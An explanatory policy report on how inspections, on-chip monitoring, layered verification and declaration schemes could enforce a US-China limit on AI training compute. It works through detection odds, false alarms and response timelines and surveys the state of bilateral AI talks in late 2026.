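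Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips at first, then reduce inspections as better on-chip monitoring became available. Keeping two inspectors on duty day and night at each of 100 sites would require about 1,000 inspectors, because each post takes about five people to staff.

Challenge inspections are meant for places that a country hasn't declared or where someone suspects a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member can't refuse. The convention's executive council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote. Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections among their methods for finding hidden chips.

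No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A country that makes an accusation risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may have to reveal how it learned about the site. The power to request one may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can tell how many.

The convention's rules would also need changes for AI. Inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before entering the country, which then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Together these periods can add up to five days, and 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three. The convention also lets the inspected country protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. That makes sense at a chemical plant, but at a data centre inspectors would need to check the computers.

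A country may refuse to admit inspectors. In 1993, North Korea rejected the IAEA's request to visit two sites suspected of holding nuclear waste, and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself. Other countries could then respond without having to prove what was at the site.

### How chips and software differ from nuclear material

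Chips are easier to count than some nuclear material because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Plutonium in a processing plant is often in solution, and some sticks to the pipes. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA assumes may be enough for a bomb.

Nuclear work leaves physical traces that computing doesn't. In 2003, the IAEA found particles of enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop, even though Iran had renovated it before letting inspectors take samples. An operator that deletes a secret model and its logs leaves nothing comparable on the chips. Inspectors would have to rely on copies of the records elsewhere, monitors that were already in place, or people who remembered the work.

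Operators can also switch chips from permitted to forbidden work within minutes, so a correct count in the morning may be out of date by the afternoon. Inspectors can remove a stock of plutonium, but they can't be sure of removing a trained model, because its owner may have copied it onto a few hard drives.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can independently check against objective standards. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to using inspectors to enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities, but it matters less for a limit on chips or training compute, which both sides can define as a number.

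### How many sites to visit

Suppose a country has declared 100 data centres, one of them is breaking the rules, and inspectors visit ten at random each month. The chance of visiting the right one is:

- In one month: 10 ÷ 100 = 10%.
- In six months: 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.
- In a year: 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

To have a 95% chance of catching the violation within six months, inspectors would have to visit about 40 sites a month. These figures also assume that inspectors always recognise the violation when they visit. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of catching it within six months falls from 47% to about 26%.

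Inspectors could do better by visiting every site before returning to any. Their chance of reaching the right one within six months would rise to 60%, and they would reach all of them within ten months. But an operator could then start a forbidden run just after a visit, knowing that nobody would return for months. Mixing planned and surprise visits would make this riskier.

Inspectors can also improve their odds by concentrating on the sites large enough for a forbidden run. If the run needs 10,000 chips and only 20 of the 100 sites have that many, ten visits a month to those 20 give a 50% chance of reaching the right site each month and a 98% chance over six months. This is another reason why a high compute threshold is easier to enforce than a low one, since inspectors would have to watch all 100 sites for a run small enough to fit at any of them.

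### False alarms

Monitoring equipment can help inspectors choose which sites to visit, but it is sometimes wrong. If it wrongly flags 2% of compliant sites each month, 100 such sites will produce about two false alarms a month, or 24 a year.

Suppose the equipment also has a 90% chance of flagging a real violation each month. While one site is breaking the rules, fewer than a third of the alarms will be real. If the country breaks the rules for six months in ten years, inspectors will receive about 240 false alarms and five real ones over the whole decade. Officials who have investigated 100 harmless alarms may not take the next one very seriously.

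Following up each alarm with a visit would still be worthwhile in this example. It would use two of the ten monthly visits, and the equipment would usually lead inspectors to the guilty site. The bigger problem is political, because an accusation can damage relations between two countries even if it turns out to be wrong. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest escalating in steps:

1. Ask the operator or its government for an explanation.
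2. Investigate the suspicious site more closely, by checking more of its chips and records or interviewing more staff.
3. Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, with the inspected country's cooperation.
4. In extreme cases, demand that some or all of the country's clusters stop while the investigation continues.
5. Impose a partial penalty, so that a country can't get away with a serious violation by dividing it into several ambiguous ones.

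The first step works best if the countries already have somewhere to discuss such questions. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a permanent commission for this purpose in 1972, as part of their agreements to limit nuclear missiles.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

A country is less likely to escape detection if inspectors use several independent methods. In a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification. In principle, each layer could check both declared and undeclared computing on its own. The paper has not had formal peer review.

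| Layer | Evidence it provides | How a violator might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records signed by the chip | Exploit a hardware flaw |
| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips | Use links that the taps don't cover |
| Power and other sensors, with recomputation | Whether declared work is genuine and accounts for the chips' activity | Hide small jobs within the margin of error |
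| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Admissions or contradictions | Choose staff who can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and hacked files | Keep the project small and closely guarded |

If each layer had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and one layer's failure didn't make another's more likely, all six would miss it only 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6% of the time. However, each layer also adds false alarms. If every layer has a 2% monthly false-alarm rate, and inspectors respond whenever any one of them raises an alarm, they will wrongly suspect about 11 of the 100 sites each month. Waiting for two layers to agree works much better:

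| When inspectors respond | Chance of detecting a violation | Sites wrongly suspected each month |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, used alone, raises an alarm | 50% | 2 |
| Any of the six raises an alarm | 98% | 11 |
| At least two of the six raise an alarm | 89% | 0.6 |

These calculations assume that the layers are independent, but the layers share several blind spots. A violator who involves very few people weakens all three layers that rely on staff. Using so few people is hard today, since the published credits for GPT-4 name 287 contributors and those for Google's Gemini name 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that the number of people needed could fall as AI systems do more of the work. A hidden stock of older chips would escape all three technical layers, because inspectors can't attach sensors to chips they haven't found and older chips lack sufficiently secure reporting.

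Suppose one violation in five uses a route that none of the layers covers, and the layers remain independent for the rest. The chance of detection with all six is then 0.8 × 98.4% ≈ 79%, and adding more layers that miss the same route cannot raise it above 80%. The true figure could be much lower, because a well-informed violator would choose the uncovered route every time. Adding one method that covers this route would therefore improve detection more than adding several that don't.

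The layers can also strengthen each other. A country that tampers with its chips needs engineers to do it, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data centre hidden underwater, where satellites can't see it. Few companies know how to build one, so someone at a contractor might reveal the project.

They expect that violators could get around the technical layers until further research makes those layers more secure. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on the three layers that rely on staff and intelligence, which are the most likely to fail together. They count inspections for undeclared clusters only as a supplement, because well-hidden sites are hard to find.

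### Three inspections or seven

Since no combination of methods is certain to work, governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect underground shocks from far away but couldn't always distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the Americans asked for seven.

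According to War on the Rocks, each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither came from a technical calculation. If one of 50 unexplained shocks in a year had been a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 6% chance of finding it, and seven a 14% chance. Inspectors could have improved those odds by choosing the most suspicious shocks, but seven inspections would still have left plenty of doubt. The Soviet Union also had to consider what inspectors might learn about its other secrets.

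The two sides disagreed over the number of inspections, the procedures and the wording of the treaty. They eventually gave up on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections, and both countries continued testing underground for more than 25 years.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

War on the Rocks argues that AI negotiators face a similar trade-off. Giving the other side more access exposes more secrets, but restricting access leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement at home can use to demand still more access. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty, so a minority could insist on more inspections than China would accept.

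The War on the Rocks article draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, stay in one place and look different from most civilian buildings, so other countries can count them from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting one may reveal a company's trade secrets. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent system of inspections. The article places AI somewhere between the two. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, train new models and analyse military intelligence.

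The article then considers an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it began. It would work as follows:

1. National laws require AI developers, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering.
2. A secretariat run jointly by both countries receives a narrow set of these records and compares them with chip inventories and other evidence.
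3. If something looks wrong, the secretariat asks for restricted access to the site.
4. The countries agree in advance on what counts as a serious violation and what happens after one.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and China declares a run on 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the run will take about 29 days. The United States then knows that China can bring that many chips together and roughly when it will have a new model. After a year of declarations, it will also know how often Chinese developers train large models, and interruptions in the records may show how reliable their chips are. China would learn the same things about American companies.

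The secretariat could instead receive only a yes or no answer to whether a run will exceed the threshold. That would reveal much less, but a false "no" would be harder to catch because the secretariat couldn't compare the number of chips and the dates with other evidence. Delaying the reports would also protect some secrets, but it would sacrifice the early warning the agreement is meant to provide.

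Better AI makes it harder in some ways to protect secrets during inspections, according to War on the Rocks, because AI systems that are good at spotting hidden training runs in the records will also be good at finding secrets there. A country must therefore consider what a rival could infer from stored data both now and with future systems.

### Ways to reduce the exposure

Secure facilities that release only a yes-or-no answer partly address this problem. Baker and colleagues warn that releasing even a few kilobytes would be riskier, because that might be enough to reveal an algorithm. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this approach with Anthropic and OpenMined, using chips with protected areas to run confidential safety tests. The partners in this trial were willing and had little reason to attack the chips' protections.

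AI systems might also replace some human inspectors. An AI auditor could follow up on suspicious results, as a person would, and the operator could erase its memory afterwards. Both countries would first have to trust the auditor, and Baker and colleagues are unsure when AI systems will be reliable enough.

A country may trust inspectors from an international agency more than a rival's officials, but an agency lacks the intelligence services of a major power. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The inspected country can also have its own staff accompany inspectors at all times, a long-standing practice in nuclear arms control.

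According to a War on the Rocks article, any system should separate proof of compliance from other information and let the inspected country confirm what inspectors collected, kept and shared. The article says this approach is unproven for AI against a determined state. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal information if inspectors receive one from every site every day, because the pattern may show when a company is busy. Combining the answers into one monthly report for the whole country would hide much of the pattern, but inspectors who received a bad result wouldn't know where to look.

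Still, some secrets are less valuable than others. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped an enemy choose targets. Sharing the locations of data centres and the number of chips in each seems no more dangerous. Model weights and training methods are far more sensitive because a rival could use them directly.

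Countries can also choose a less demanding agreement. Under the declaration scheme in War on the Rocks, each side warns the other of its large training runs, but their size isn't limited. This is easier to accept than a cap because both countries can continue developing AI. It also reduces the temptation to cheat, since a developer can carry out any run it declares and gains only surprise by hiding one.

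But this kind of agreement doesn't directly stop anyone from building a dangerous model, so it would not satisfy Scher and colleagues. It also depends on both countries believing that a small lead won't last. If the leading country expects a small lead to become permanent dominance, it has little reason to warn its rival.

### Finding a violation in time

Inspectors need to find a forbidden run early enough for somebody to stop it. The IAEA schedules its inspections by how quickly a country could turn different materials into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work. For AI, the equivalent deadline is the length of the training run minus the time needed to confirm the violation, agree on a response and carry it out.

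For example, inspectors might visit every site once a month or receive daily reports from monitoring equipment. Suppose the other steps take the same time in both cases:

- Detect the violation: up to 30 days with monthly visits, or one day with daily reports.
- Confirm it with a challenge inspection: five days.
- Decide what to do: 14 days.
- Stop the run: seven days.

The total is 56 days with monthly visits and 27 days with daily reports. If the countries agreed in advance that an alarm automatically stops the cluster, the total might be two days. The table compares these times with how long a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes at 40% utilisation.

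| H100s used | Length of run | Monthly visits | Daily reports | Daily reports and an automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 233 days to spare | 262 days to spare | 287 days to spare |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 40 days to spare | 69 days to spare | 94 days to spare |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 27 days late | 2 days to spare | 27 days to spare |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 53 days late | 24 days late | 1 day to spare |

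Monthly visits would be enough for slow runs, but not for a company that can put 100,000 chips on one job. Visiting ten times as often would cost roughly ten times as much, and wouldn't shorten the three weeks that governments take to decide and act. Automatic stops save the most time, but with two false alarms a month, they would interrupt about 24 harmless data centres a year, some of which might serve hospitals or banks.

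Stopping a run near its end may also be too late. A model that has finished 90% of its training could already be nearly as capable as planned, and the developer could copy it and continue training elsewhere. Inspectors would have to secure the weights as well as stop the chips. But a newly trained model usually needs post-training and testing before it is very useful, which gives governments somewhat more time than the table suggests.

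### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China are discussing AI, but as of early December 2026 they had announced no limits on training and no inspections. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The US government calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

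On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing these methods could eventually help them agree on what to measure. The incident channel is more limited than the scheme in War on the Rocks because it provides a warning after something has gone wrong, rather than before a large training run begins.

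Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The new American restrictions on AI chips caused friction, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Both governments had promised that the AI dialogue would meet in or by November, but reports of the summit don't make clear whether a separate session took place.

Bessent said after the summit that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be hard to check because a human who approves every machine recommendation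 looks much the same from outside as one who considers each carefully.

VOA also reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That makes an international inspection agency unlikely for now, though the United States and China might still be able to make a direct arrangement. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

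The American and Chinese armed forces are also talking. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports two rounds of talks in November, one on crisis communications and one on unsafe encounters. But progress on a memorandum to prevent accidents has been slow, partly because officials in the American administration disagree about it. An agreement to let inspectors into data centres would expose far more than that memorandum, and would probably take longer to negotiate.
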